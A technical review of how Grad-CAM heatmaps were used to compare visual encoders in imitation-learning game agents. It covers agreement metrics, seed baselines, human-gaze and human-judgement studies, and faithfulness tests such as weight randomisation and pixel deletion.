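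Augmentation made a far larger difference than freezing did. Averaged across encoders, the end-to-end agents made 1.9 kills a minute without augmentation and 10.0 with it, while the frozen ones, which had no augmentation, made 3.3. Adding augmentation alone raised the ResNet 128 from 0.38 to 17.40. The frozen encoders did slightly better in the fair comparison, where neither group has augmentation.

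Overfitting is the likely reason. Forty-five minutes at 16 frames per second is about 43,000 frames, all from one player in one arena, and an end-to-end encoder can fit the details of those frames without learning to recognise enemies in general. The training losses are consistent with this explanation, because augmentation generally raised the loss while improving play. Augmentation might also have helped the frozen encoders' policy heads, or it might have done little because those encoders were already trained on varied images. Training a few of those agents on augmented images would show which. *Augmentations for Robust and Efficient Imitation Learning in Streamed Video Games* (Microsoft Research, 2026) studies augmentation for similar agents in games played over a network, where delay and compression distort the picture.

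Image resizing seems unlikely to account for DINOv2's poor results. In the first version of the paper, Schäfer and colleagues tested only three encoders in Counter-Strike and suspected that resizing had harmed the small DINOv2 encoder. The recordings are only 280 by 150 pixels, so the software had to stretch their height to fit the encoder's 224-pixel input. The researchers imitated this processing in Minecraft, where they had larger originals. The largest DINOv2 encoder still succeeded in 32% of attempts and CLIP ResNet50 in 19%, the same as without it. FocalNet Large fell from 16% to 13.5% and Stable Diffusion from 20% to 15.5%, but both drops are within the variation between seeds.

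### From action outputs to one heatmap

The researchers used the pytorch-grad-cam library and averaged the maps for all of an agent's action outputs, so each picture combines ten maps in Minecraft, three in Counter-Strike and fifteen in Minecraft Dungeons. The average depends on whether the software rescales each map first, as the example with the enemy, the tree and the inventory icon showed. The researchers don't say whether it does.

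The appendix shows three screenshots per game, each with heatmaps for all 22 encoders, or 198 heatmaps in total. They all come from seed 0. The main text has one screenshot per game with the maps of four encoders, which Schäfer and colleagues chose because they were among the best in that game:

| Game | End-to-end encoders shown | Frozen encoders shown |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft Dungeons | ResNet 128 and custom ViT 128, both augmented | DINOv2 ViT-S/14 and ViT-B/14 |
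| Minecraft | Custom ViT 256 and ViT Tiny | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/14 |
| Counter-Strike | ResNet 128 and Impala ResNet, both augmented | CLIP ViT-B/16 and ResNet50 |

This selection makes sense for illustrating good agents, but it is less useful for explaining why some agents are bad. The most informative Minecraft comparison for that would be between the large CLIP and DINOv2 transformers, which have nearly the same design but succeeded in 11% and 32% of attempts, respectively. The main text includes only the DINOv2 map.

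Using a single seed for a heatmap is a problem when performance varies widely between seeds. The augmented Impala ResNet averaged 11.73 kills a minute in Counter-Strike with a standard deviation of 8.42, so its three agents must have differed considerably in performance. The heatmap in the main text comes from one of them, but the paper doesn't report that agent's score. A map that highlights the enemy would mean something different coming from the best of the three agents than from the worst.

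The paper also doesn't say what was in the agents' memories when the researchers drew the maps. An empty memory would be less unusual for these agents than for most, because every training sequence began with one at a random point in the recordings. But only one training frame in a hundred was the first in its sequence. *Interpretability in Action*, a study of OpenAI's VPT agent, suggests that earlier frames matter in Minecraft. While making a diamond pickaxe, that agent attended to its last four frames and to several key frames further back in its six-second memory. VPT is a different kind of network, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to an LSTM.

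Averaging is a particular problem in Counter-Strike, because two of the three outputs are camera movements and the standard map for each covers only one direction. Suppose the horizontal map covers only turns to the right and an agent detects enemies equally well on both sides. An enemy on the right scores 1 in the horizontal map, 0 in the vertical map and 1 in the firing map, which averages to 0.67. The same enemy on the left scores 0, 0 and 1, which averages to 0.33. It looks half as important, although the agent responds to it just as strongly. The paper doesn't mention drawing maps for both directions.

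### What the researchers saw

In Minecraft, according to Schäfer and colleagues, most encoders focused on nearby terrain, wood and signs of progress in chopping the tree. In Counter-Strike, many focused on the areas around enemies and on the edges of obstacles where an enemy might appear, though this was less clear for most frozen encoders. In Minecraft Dungeons, many focused on the player's character and on enemies. The researchers suggest that other highlights there might mark waypoints the agent uses to navigate the level.

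They take this as a sign that both kinds of encoder capture information relevant to the tasks. They add that the maps "vary greatly between images and visual encoders", which makes general conclusions difficult. The 2023 version described the Minecraft and Minecraft Dungeons maps in much the same words but without this warning.

The warning is justified, and the descriptions give further reason for caution because terrain and wood can fill most of a Minecraft frame. If they cover 70% of the screen, a highlight placed at random has a 70% chance of landing on them, so seeing it there is weak evidence that the agent has learned anything about trees. A highlight on signs of progress in chopping is better evidence because those signs cover little of the screen. To tell whether the match is better than chance, someone would need to outline the objects in each frame and compare the share of the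 heatmap that falls on them with the share of the screen they cover.

In Minecraft Dungeons the player's character is always in the centre of the frame, so an encoder whose heatmaps are always brightest in the middle would appear to focus on the character. The highlights on enemies are more informative because enemies move. The suggestion about waypoints is reasonable for an agent that has to navigate a level, but it could explain almost any highlight that isn't on a character or an enemy. It would be more convincing if the highlights stayed on the same doorway or path as the view moved.

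The Minecraft maps also do little to explain the scores. Most encoders highlighted the same kinds of things, yet their success rates ranged from 4% to 32%. The difference must come mostly from something the descriptions leave out, such as how precisely the embedding represents the distance to the trunk, or how the policy head uses that information. The description "wood and terrain" doesn't distinguish the encoders, though a finer comparison of the maps might.

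The maps work better as a rough check for obvious faults. If an agent had learned to chop trees by watching the row of items at the bottom of the screen, the heatmaps might well have shown it, and the researchers report no such case. But the check covers only nine screenshots, which could easily miss a shortcut that the agent uses only in some situations.

### Do the heatmaps explain the weaker play in Counter-Strike?

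Counter-Strike is the only game where the researchers' description of the heatmaps matches the scores. The frozen encoders played worse than the best end-to-end ones, and most of their heatmaps were less clearly tied to enemies. Schäfer and colleagues explain the scores by noting that enemies hardly stand out from the grey background. This would also account for the heatmaps, but they don't necessarily confirm it.

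The augmentation results count against this reading. The ResNet 128 without augmentation was trained end to end on this game and had to find the same enemies against the same grey background, but it made fewer kills than any of the frozen encoders. If focusing on enemies explains good play, its heatmaps should be at least as unclear as those of the frozen encoders, while those of the augmented ResNet 128 should be clear. The two ResNets have the same architecture, grid and target layer, so few of the usual objections to comparing heatmaps apply. The appendix shows heatmaps from both on the same three screenshots, but the paper does not discuss them as a pair.

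The frozen embeddings must contain some information about the enemies, because CLIP ViT-B/16's agent killed six a minute. Kills seem hard to get by luck in this task, since the agent with an unaugmented ViT Tiny managed about one every eleven minutes. The embeddings may still represent enemies too coarsely for accurate aim. Training a small network to predict the nearest enemy's position from the frozen embedding alone would test this directly. If the predictions were good, the policy head must have failed to use information that it had, but if they were poor, the grey background would be a much more likely explanation.

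The frozen encoders' Counter-Strike maps may also be unclear because the agents play badly, in which case the maps would not help explain the bad play. A policy head that has learned little about enemies may produce a vague map even if its encoder represents them perfectly. Luo and colleagues' faulty drone policy and Rosynski and colleagues' less well-trained agents both produced strange or inverted maps.

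Some of the vagueness in the heatmaps may come from Grad-CAM itself. CLIP ResNet50 has a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers about 40 by 21 pixels of a 280 by 150 Counter-Strike frame, which is probably larger than a distant enemy. The artefact tokens found in large DINOv2 encoders could add bright spots on blank walls. Neither problem affects all the frozen encoders, and CLIP ViT-B/16 has a reasonably fine grid, so these problems explain at most part of the vagueness.

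Research on robots suggests another possible cause, which a heatmap of a single frame would not show. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* that frozen encoders do poorly in tasks that require a sense of time, and that even minor changes to a scene can impair their performance. Shooting a moving enemy depends on timing. But chopping a tree also takes a sequence of actions, and a frozen encoder did best there, so this explanation is incomplete without a reason why Counter-Strike is so much more demanding.

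On the available evidence, the lack of augmentation is the most likely main cause of the frozen encoders' deficit, and the heatmaps add little to the case for the grey background. The scores alone point to augmentation, because they include a comparison in which only augmentation changed. There is no such comparison for the heatmaps, which are described only as less clear for most frozen encoders, with no indication of how many were unclear or by how much.

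### What the study did not measure

The researchers judged the maps by eye. They don't report how they chose the screenshots, and nothing suggests that the people looking at the maps were unaware of which encoder had produced which. Someone who knows that a map belongs to the best agent may find it easier to see an enemy under the red patch. Several inexpensive measurements would have made the comparison stronger:

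- how much of each map falls on enemies, trees or the character, over hundreds of frames instead of three;
- how much the maps of one encoder vary between its three seeds, which sets the minimum difference between two encoders that would be worth explaining;
- separate maps for the actions, so that "attack" and "turn left" do not share one picture;
- maps from a frozen encoder with an untrained policy head, to see how much of the highlighting is there before the agent has learned anything;
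- the change in the action outputs when the highlighted region is covered up.

The software already supported part of this. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* (Gildenblat and contributors, 2021), the library's description, lists measures that remove the regions a map marks as most or least important and record how the output changes. The library also includes HiResCAM, which would have been a useful check on the encoders that pass flattened grids to the policy head, and it accepts custom targets, so maps for both camera directions need only a few lines of code. Schäfer and colleagues report using none of these options, probably because the heatmaps were a small addition to a study about performance. Their trained agents would suit a more careful comparison because they all use the same policy head design and their scores are already known.

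*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), a later paper on similar agents, trains a single model to play a range of 3D games from raw images and studies the causal confusion described earlier. An agent may have this confusion even when its heatmap is centred on an enemy.

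## Measuring how far heatmaps from different encoders agree

Schäfer and colleagues judged their 198 heatmaps by eye. Visual inspection can reveal that something is odd, but a numerical measure is needed to tell whether heatmaps from two encoders differ more than those from two training runs of the same encoder. Some measures compare two heatmaps with each other, and others compare one heatmap with the objects in the frame. Different measures can give sharply different results for the same pair of heatmaps.

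### One pair of maps, five scores

Suppose two agents see the same frame, and software reduces each agent's heatmap to a strip of eight cells. An enemy fills cells 7 and 8.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, encoder A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Heat, encoder B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the values in two maps rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.56. Spearman's rank correlation first replaces each value by its rank, from coldest to hottest, so it doesn't matter how far a map's peak stands out from the rest. If no values are tied, it equals

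ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of cells and d is the difference between a cell's two ranks. The first four cells have the same ranks in both maps, and the other four differ by 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 16)/(8 × 63) = 0.81.

The maps highlight different places despite their rank correlation of 0.81. Rank correlation gives the order of the cold cells as much weight as the order of the hot ones, and most of a game frame is usually cold.

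Intersection over union (IoU) compares only the hottest 5%, 15% or 25% of each map. It is the number of pixels in both selections divided by the number in at least one. In the example, the hottest 25% is cells 7 and 8 for encoder A and cells 5 and 6 for encoder B, so the IoU is 0. Two selections placed at random would have an IoU of about 0.03 at 5%, 0.08 at 15% and 0.14 at 25%, so an IoU value is hard to interpret without its threshold.

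The pointing game tests only whether the hottest point of a heatmap lies on the object. By this measure, encoder A scores a hit and encoder B a miss. Selvaraju and colleagues used a version in which a map whose maximum was too low gave no point, which counted as a hit if the object wasn't in the photograph. Grad-CAM was right 70.58% of the time, against 60.30% for an older method. This version would suit games, where there is often no enemy on the screen, but the threshold has to be applied to the values before rescaling, because every rescaled map has a maximum of 1.

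Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, point out that the pointing game overlooks heat in the wrong places. A map that is hottest on the enemy and almost as hot all over the sky still scores a hit. The share of heat on the object avoids this problem. *OGAM* (2026), a study of robot policies, computes it from object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. For object o, the share is

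s_o = Σ_p a_p c_p,o

Here a_p is the heat on patch p, scaled so that the heat on all patches sums to 1, and c_p,o is the fraction of patch p that object o covers. The enemy gets 19/40, or 47.5%, of encoder A's heat and 11/40, or 27.5%, of encoder B's. It covers 25% of the strip, so encoder B's map puts hardly more heat on it than an even spread would. Dividing an object's share of heat by its share of area makes large and small objects easier to compare. For the enemy, this ratio is 1.9 with encoder A and 1.1 with encoder B.

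### Where the masks come from, and what a good score means

A game engine can supply exact masks because it determines which object appears at each pixel. *OGAM* takes its masks from a simulator and suggests that a segmentation model could predict them for a real robot. A segmentation model would also work for commercial games whose engines researchers can't access.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to Atari agents. It adds up the saliency on each labelled object, such as the ball or the paddle, and averages the totals over 50 frames, each of which contains all the objects with no overlap. The frames stay the same throughout training, so any change in the totals must come from the network's weights. Comparing encoders on a fixed set of frames has the same advantage, although the encoders may still receive the frames at different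 sizes.

Pham and Cangelosi, in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, show that enlarging a heatmap can shift its highlights away from the objects, because the filters' windows overlap. For example, suppose a layer moves 8-pixel filters across an 84-pixel frame in steps of 4 pixels, which gives 20 cells per row. The leftmost cell's window is centred on pixel 4, but the enlarged map draws that cell centred on pixel 2.1. An error of about two pixels could make a highlight miss a small object, such as the ball in Pong. Widening each object's mask by about one cell would prevent most such misses, as long as the area calculation also uses the widened mask.

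A high score also doesn't show that an encoder is good. Hundal and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that encouraged Grad-CAM heat inside the mask and discouraged it outside. On photographs of pets, the maps' IoU with the masks was between 67% and 80%, depending on the network, compared with at most 5% for networks trained with rough regions suggested by CLIP. They also trained agents on four tasks in ViZDoom, a research platform built on the shooter Doom, using the value estimate as the target because no action is known to be correct. The overlap improved significantly there too, while play was similar or better. Training for overlap can therefore raise it a great deal without making the agents play much better.

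### Why smooth and coarse maps agree too easily

Smoothing heatmaps or lowering their resolution can change the correlation between them, even though the networks stay the same. Suppose each map is a strip of eight cells, and the only hot cell is cell 5 in encoder A's map and cell 6 in encoder B's. The Pearson correlation is −0.14. If software replaces each cell with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the hot areas become cells 4–6 and cells 5–7, and the correlation rises to 0.47. If it instead merges each original strip into four wider cells, both hot cells fall into the same one and the correlation is 1.

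Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth. Enlarging a 7 by 7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels produces 50,176 values from 49. The hottest 5% of those pixels cover an area of about two and a half grid cells, so an IoU at that threshold depends on very few of the original values. Any significance test that treats the pixels as independent observations will give p-values that are far too small.

Reducing all maps to a common grid prevents resolution from giving one pair of encoders an advantage over another. To estimate how much agreement to expect from encoders that have nothing in common, one can also compare encoder A's map of one frame with encoder B's map of an unrelated frame. If the correlation is still 0.4, the grid and the usual screen layout produce roughly that much agreement, and only agreement above 0.4 reflects the contents of the frame.

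### Seeds as the yardstick

The comparison also needs an upper reference point, which is the agreement between maps from agents with the same encoder. Even these maps don't agree perfectly, because retraining an agent with a new seed changes its weights and therefore its maps. If two DINOv2 agents' maps correlate at 0.6 and a DINOv2 agent's maps correlate with a CLIP agent's at 0.58, changing the encoder affects the maps about as much as retraining does. The 22-encoder study's maps came from one seed, so they can't be used to make this comparison.

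Encoders may differ in how consistent they are, which complicates matters. Let r_A be the average correlation between seeds of encoder A, and r_B the same for encoder B. If each map is the encoder's typical map plus variation that is independent between seeds, the highest correlation to expect between an A map and a B map is

r_max = √(r_A × r_B)

If r_A is 0.9 and r_B is 0.4, r_max is 0.6, even when the two encoders' typical maps are identical. An observed correlation of 0.55 would then be close to the maximum. Comparing it only with r_A would make encoder B's unreliable training look like a difference in what the encoders rely on.

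What this yardstick measures also depends on how the encoder was trained. Seeds of a frozen encoder differ only in the policy head, so high agreement between their heatmaps is easier to achieve. That agreement does not show whether retraining the encoder would produce the same features.

### Small heads on six frozen encoders

The closest published test of this kind uses still images instead of games. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained small networks on top of frozen encoders to predict people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images look. They used 1,367 images with average ratings from 25 people. The six encoders were all convolutional: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, a ResNet trained without labels.

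For each encoder, the researchers trained ten variants of the head, a network with two hidden layers and a single output. The variants differed in their random starting weights and in how the images were split into training and test sets. Before drawing the Grad-CAM maps, the researchers removed channels from the target layer one at a time for as long as this reduced the prediction error on the images to be explained, so the maps describe slightly trimmed networks.

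They measured agreement on 138 images. For each image and encoder, they compared all 45 pairs among the ten maps. The last column of the table shows how closely the variants' predictions agreed.

| Encoder | Correlation between maps | IoU, hottest 5% | IoU, hottest 25% | Correlation between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
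| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

How similar the heatmaps appear depends a good deal on the measure. DenseNet161's correlation of 0.78 suggests fairly good agreement, but its IoU of 0.41 means that only about 58% of the hottest pixels in one map are also among the hottest in another. DenseNet161's variants also agreed more closely in their predictions than VGG16's did, but much less closely in their maps, so similar predictions didn't guarantee similar maps.

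To compare encoders, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each encoder's ten maps and correlated the averages. Agreement between encoders was weak to moderate, and much lower than agreement within an encoder. The two VGG networks differed most from the rest. Agreement was strong on some images and very weak on others, so a few selected images could support almost any conclusion about how far encoders agree.

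The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable. Averaging ten maps removes much of the variation between heads, which should raise agreement between encoders, so it can't explain the low agreement. The figures across encoders are also Spearman correlations, while the paper doesn't specify the type of correlation for Grad-CAM within an encoder. This is less of a concern because the paper's IoU results show the same pattern. Resolution may explain part of the VGG difference, since VGG maps start from a 14 by 14 grid and ResNet152 maps from a 7 by 7 grid.

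The researchers repeated the comparison with two methods that hide parts of the image. One of them, pixel masking, blanks out squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels around every pixel and averages the resulting drops in the prediction. Its maps had almost no correlation across encoders, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. Masking took about two hours per image for all 60 variants, so the researchers used one variant per encoder and didn't measure how well masking maps agree between variants of the same encoder. The near-zero correlations could therefore come from noisy maps as easily as from differences between encoders. Re Depaolini and Hasson also note that these maps are much less smoothed than Grad-CAM's, which may limit the correlation.

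The other method, LIME, divides the image into as many as 150 regions, hides random combinations of them 1,200 times, and fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions. LIME maps correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 within an encoder, which provides a baseline for comparing encoders. Correlations across encoders were again fairly low. This is better evidence that the encoders really differ, though the linear models explained only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' predictions.

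Consistent maps can also come from a network that has learned the wrong thing. People's authenticity ratings correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of image quality. After the researchers controlled for quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no relation to authenticity, while the other four networks' predictions still had a modest one. Yet the VGG maps were among the most consistent. All ten heads had apparently learned the same shortcut, so comparing maps between seeds couldn't reveal it.

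Game agents may not reach a consistency of 0.99. The ten heads here made similar predictions, whereas the three Minecraft agents that shared a frozen CLIP ResNet50 differed widely in how well they played, and their policy heads are larger and have memory. On the other hand, encoders might agree more in games, because a game has enemies and trees that an encoder more or less has to detect, while authenticity may depend on many cues spread over the image. The study therefore gives a good reason to measure agreement in game agents, but we can't predict the result from it.

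### Two tests that found more agreement

An older test on chest X-rays seems to contradict these findings. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to detect pneumonia. For each of five saliency methods, they compared the maps from two separately trained copies of the InceptionV3 architecture, then the maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. By rank correlation, Grad-CAM's maps were the most alike across architectures, and those of two pixel-level methods were the least alike.

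"Most alike" only ranks the methods against each other, so even the top method's maps may agree weakly. Grad-CAM also agreed better across encoders than pixel masking did in Re Depaolini and Hasson's study. A coarse method has an advantage in any such ranking, and X-rays add to it because the lungs are in much the same place in every picture. Arun and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as "highly agnostic to model architecture", which they count in its favour. That makes sense for finding pneumonia, but it could be a weakness for comparing encoders, since a method that produces similar maps for any network will hide real differences.

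In *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023) compared heatmaps indirectly. They multiplied each pixel of an image by its value in one network's heatmap, which darkened everything the map didn't highlight, and gave the result to other networks. If the other networks could still recognise the object, the highlighted region contained information they could use too. The table gives the accuracy with Grad-CAM maps for three sizes of the convolutional network EfficientNet and one vision transformer.

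| Network that supplied the heatmap | Network tested | Whole image | Highlighted parts only | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B7 | 78.5% | 58.9% | 19.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B6 | 75.9% | 55.7% | 20.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B5 | 77.3% | 57.2% | 20.0 |
| Vision transformer | Vision transformer | 89.9% | 58.6% | 31.4 |
| Vision transformer | EfficientNet-B6 | 75.9% | 44.2% | 31.7 |
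| Vision transformer | EfficientNet-B5 | 77.3% | 43.5% | 33.8 |

The other networks lost about as much accuracy as the network that supplied the map. The transformer's maps lowered accuracy more than EfficientNet-B7's did, but the transformer's own accuracy fell almost as much as the convolutional networks'. Its maps probably do more harm because they darken too much of the picture, not because the two kinds of network need different parts of it. With a second method, which searches for a mask that keeps the network confident of its answer, every network lost less than 5 points of accuracy.

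Kadir and colleagues conclude that different architectures learn shared features. The results are consistent with this, but they are also consistent with networks using different parts of the same object. One may recognise a dog by its ears and the other by its fur, and a mask that leaves the whole dog visible will let both recognise it. The test also lacks a control mask consisting of a blob of the same size in the middle of the picture. Photographs tend to have their subject there, so such a mask might work nearly as well.

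### Comparing heatmaps with human gaze

Several studies of Atari agents use human players as a reference. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) compared maps with the predictions of a model trained on players' eye movements in six games. They made the maps without Grad-CAM, by training one network to select the parts of the frame from which another could predict the player's action. They did this separately for human players and trained agents.

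The score is the share of predicted gaze that falls inside the highlighted cells, divided by the share of cells that are highlighted. A random map scores 1. The agents' maps averaged 3.25 and the human players' maps 3.75. A blob in the centre of the screen, with as many cells as the human players' maps but no information about the frame, scored 2.92. The human players' maps scored higher than the blob in five of the six games, most clearly in Freeway (5.57 to 1.68). In the driving game Enduro, the blob scored higher (5.05 to 3.36). Over all six games, the human players' lead over the blob was not statistically significant.

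*CR-Eyes* (2026), which models how people sample the screen in Atari games, reports that human players look mostly at the centre. Any encoder whose heatmaps are usually warm in the middle will therefore seem to focus where humans do.

It's also doubtful that an agent's heatmaps should match human gaze. According to Krauss and Yairi, earlier work by Guo and colleagues found that agents failed more often when their saliency maps diverged from human gaze, which suggests that gaze is at least informative. But people can track things without looking directly at them. When Krauss and Yairi trained agents on only the 16% of each frame that their model ranked highest for gaze, the agents played poorly in all six games. Object masks are the better reference for comparing encoders because they don't assume that the agent should play like a person.

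### Can people tell the difference?

Human judgement would be less of a concern if people could read these maps reliably. Two studies by Selvaraju and colleagues suggest they can. Both used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by a much finer gradient map, so viewers saw detailed outlines instead of the usual coloured blobs.

In one study, 43 online workers saw maps made from photographs with two kinds of object and named the kind each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with the fine gradient map alone. If they had to choose between the two kinds of object, guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so even the better result is modest.

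The other study is closer to a comparison of encoders. In it, 54 workers compared two classifiers, VGG-16 and the older and less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both had labelled correctly. The workers saw a map from each network and rated how reliable one was relative to the other, from −2 (clearly less reliable) to +2 (clearly more reliable). VGG-16 averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with the fine gradient map. The paper doesn't give the percentage of workers who chose VGG-16.

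The workers favoured the better network, but the study tested only one pair of networks. They may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps looked cleaner, and it also happened to be more accurate. Among game-playing encoders, cleaner maps may just come from a finer grid. Draelos and Carin's volunteers often judged the less accurate of two maps to be more focused on the object.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) asked people a harder question, to which the researchers knew the answer. They trained classifiers on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with the captions written on the pictures. The captions were always right in one version and random in another. The researchers then tested each classifier on pictures without captions to find out whether it had relied on the caption or on the rest of the image.

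Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps from one of these classifiers and rated how important the image and the caption had been to it. Their ratings correctly identified the more important input 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

These maps came from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two methods that score individual pixels. Grad-CAM might do better, because it is easier to tell a coarse blob over the caption from one over the cab than to tell two sets of fine speckles apart, but the study didn't test this. Its question is still the one that matters for encoders, because working out what a network relied on requires reading the map correctly. People can pick the better network without doing that, as long as good networks have nicer maps.

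### A measurement plan for game frames

The agents from the 22-encoder study, or similar ones, would suit a comparison along these lines:

1. **Frames.** Take a few hundred frames from many recorded clips that none of the agents trained on. Leave several seconds between frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and add little information. Play every clip through every agent from the start, so that the agents' memories contain the same history.
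2. **Targets.** Explain the same outputs for all agents, such as the attack logit and both directions of each camera movement. Keep the maps separate and save their values before rescaling.
3. **Grid.** Average all maps down to the coarsest grid in the comparison. On a 7 by 7 grid, the hottest 5% is only two or three cells, so the hottest 25%, about twelve cells, is a steadier choice for IoU. Report rank correlation as well.
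4. **Seeds.** Train at least four agents per encoder. Compute the agreement between agents that share an encoder and between agents that don't.
5. **Objects.** Get masks from the game engine for enemies, trees, the player's character and the on-screen displays. For each kind of object, divide its share of the heat by its share of the area.
6. **Baselines.** Score a blob in the centre of the screen with the same number of highlighted cells. Also score each agent's map of one frame against the objects in another, which accounts for any habit of highlighting the same part of the screen.

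The fourth step uses four seeds per encoder because the agents are the independent observations, not the pixels or frames. Researchers can test whether two encoders differ by shuffling the agents between the two groups and checking how often a random grouping separates the maps as well as the real one does. With three seeds per encoder, the six agents can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four seeds, the eight agents can form two groups of four in 35 ways, which lowers it to about 0.03. Extra seeds take little extra compute for frozen encoders, because researchers can reuse the stored embeddings.

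The centre-of-screen baseline matters most in Minecraft Dungeons, because the player's character is always in the middle of the screen. The share of heat on enemies is therefore the more useful score there.

Researchers should also use a rule to choose which frames to publish. They could rank the frames by how well the encoders' heatmaps agree, then print the middle frame and one from near each end. Readers would then see a typical case, and researchers wouldn't have to choose frames by how convincing their heatmaps look.

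## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the network's computation

Two encoders' heatmaps can agree closely and both be wrong about what the networks use. The claim that the output depends on the highlighted region, the second of the three set out at the start, therefore needs separate tests. Researchers have tested it by randomising the network's weights, covering the highlighted pixels, training networks whose reasoning they already know, and altering a network so that its heatmap changes while its behaviour stays the same.

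### Randomising the weights

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from the output back to the input. After each of the 17 steps, they compared the new heatmap with the original. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of those labels, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

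Grad-CAM passed because its heatmaps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and so did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods. Both looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network. This casts doubt on Selvaraju and colleagues' studies of human judgement, which used Guided Grad-CAM, because much of the detail in those pictures might have looked the same with an untrained network.

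Passing the randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the weights. A program that generated random noise using the weights as a seed would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to its own transformer's maps and finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. It concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which the result does not establish.

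Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the test actually favours noise. One of its usual measures is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. For patches A and B, it includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within each patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance near zero, which brings the factor close to zero, and the test counts low similarity as good. Grad-CAM has the opposite problem. By this index, Adebayo and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did, perhaps because they are so smooth. Grad-CAM's pass therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

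Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so even a perfectly faithful map should keep some of its shape. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of sky, the upper layers can't respond to it either. In Grad-CAM, a cell where every channel is zero scores zero whatever the importance weights are. Binder and colleagues also randomised single layers of a ResNet and found that the class scores before and after randomisation were still correlated, because the network's skip connections carry information around each layer.

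The result also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that standard test photographs have one object in the middle, which even an untrained network may highlight. They made pictures that combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, because it highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Images from Minecraft Dungeons resemble the original photographs more than the combined ones, because the player's character is always in the centre.

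The most useful randomisation test for comparing encoders randomises only the policy head. If a DINOv2 agent's heatmap still highlights the tree afterwards, the highlight is poor evidence that the agent learned to use the tree. But the amount a map changes is a poor basis for ranking encoders, because noisy maps change a great deal whether or not they are faithful.

### Covering the highlighted pixels

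The deletion test measures dependence more directly. For an agent's attack logit, it works like this:

1. Record the logit for the original frame.
2. Sort the pixels from hottest to coldest.
3. Blur the hottest 5%, run the network again and record the new logit.
4. Continue until the whole frame is blurred, then compute the area under the curve of logits.
5. Repeat with the pixels in random order.

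If the map is faithful, blurring the hottest pixels first should make the logit fall sooner than blurring pixels in random order, which gives a smaller area under the curve. The test records the logit because the probability barely changes when the agent is very confident. The insertion test starts from the blurred frame and restores the hottest pixels first, so a larger area is better. If the agent has an LSTM, the blur should also cover the same objects in the preceding frames, or the agent may respond from memory.

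Redundant inputs can make a correct heatmap appear to fail the test. Suppose an agent attacks if it detects either of two enemies. Blurring one enemy changes the output little until the second is blurred too. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, therefore prefer to remove the inputs the map ranks lowest first and see how long the network keeps giving the right answer.

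A more serious objection is that a blurred frame is unlike anything in the training data. The logit may fall because the frame is unusual, or because the agent responds to the blur as it would to smoke. Binder and colleagues chose blurred patches over plain squares because blurring keeps the images closer to natural ones, but they acknowledge that the altered images are still outliers.

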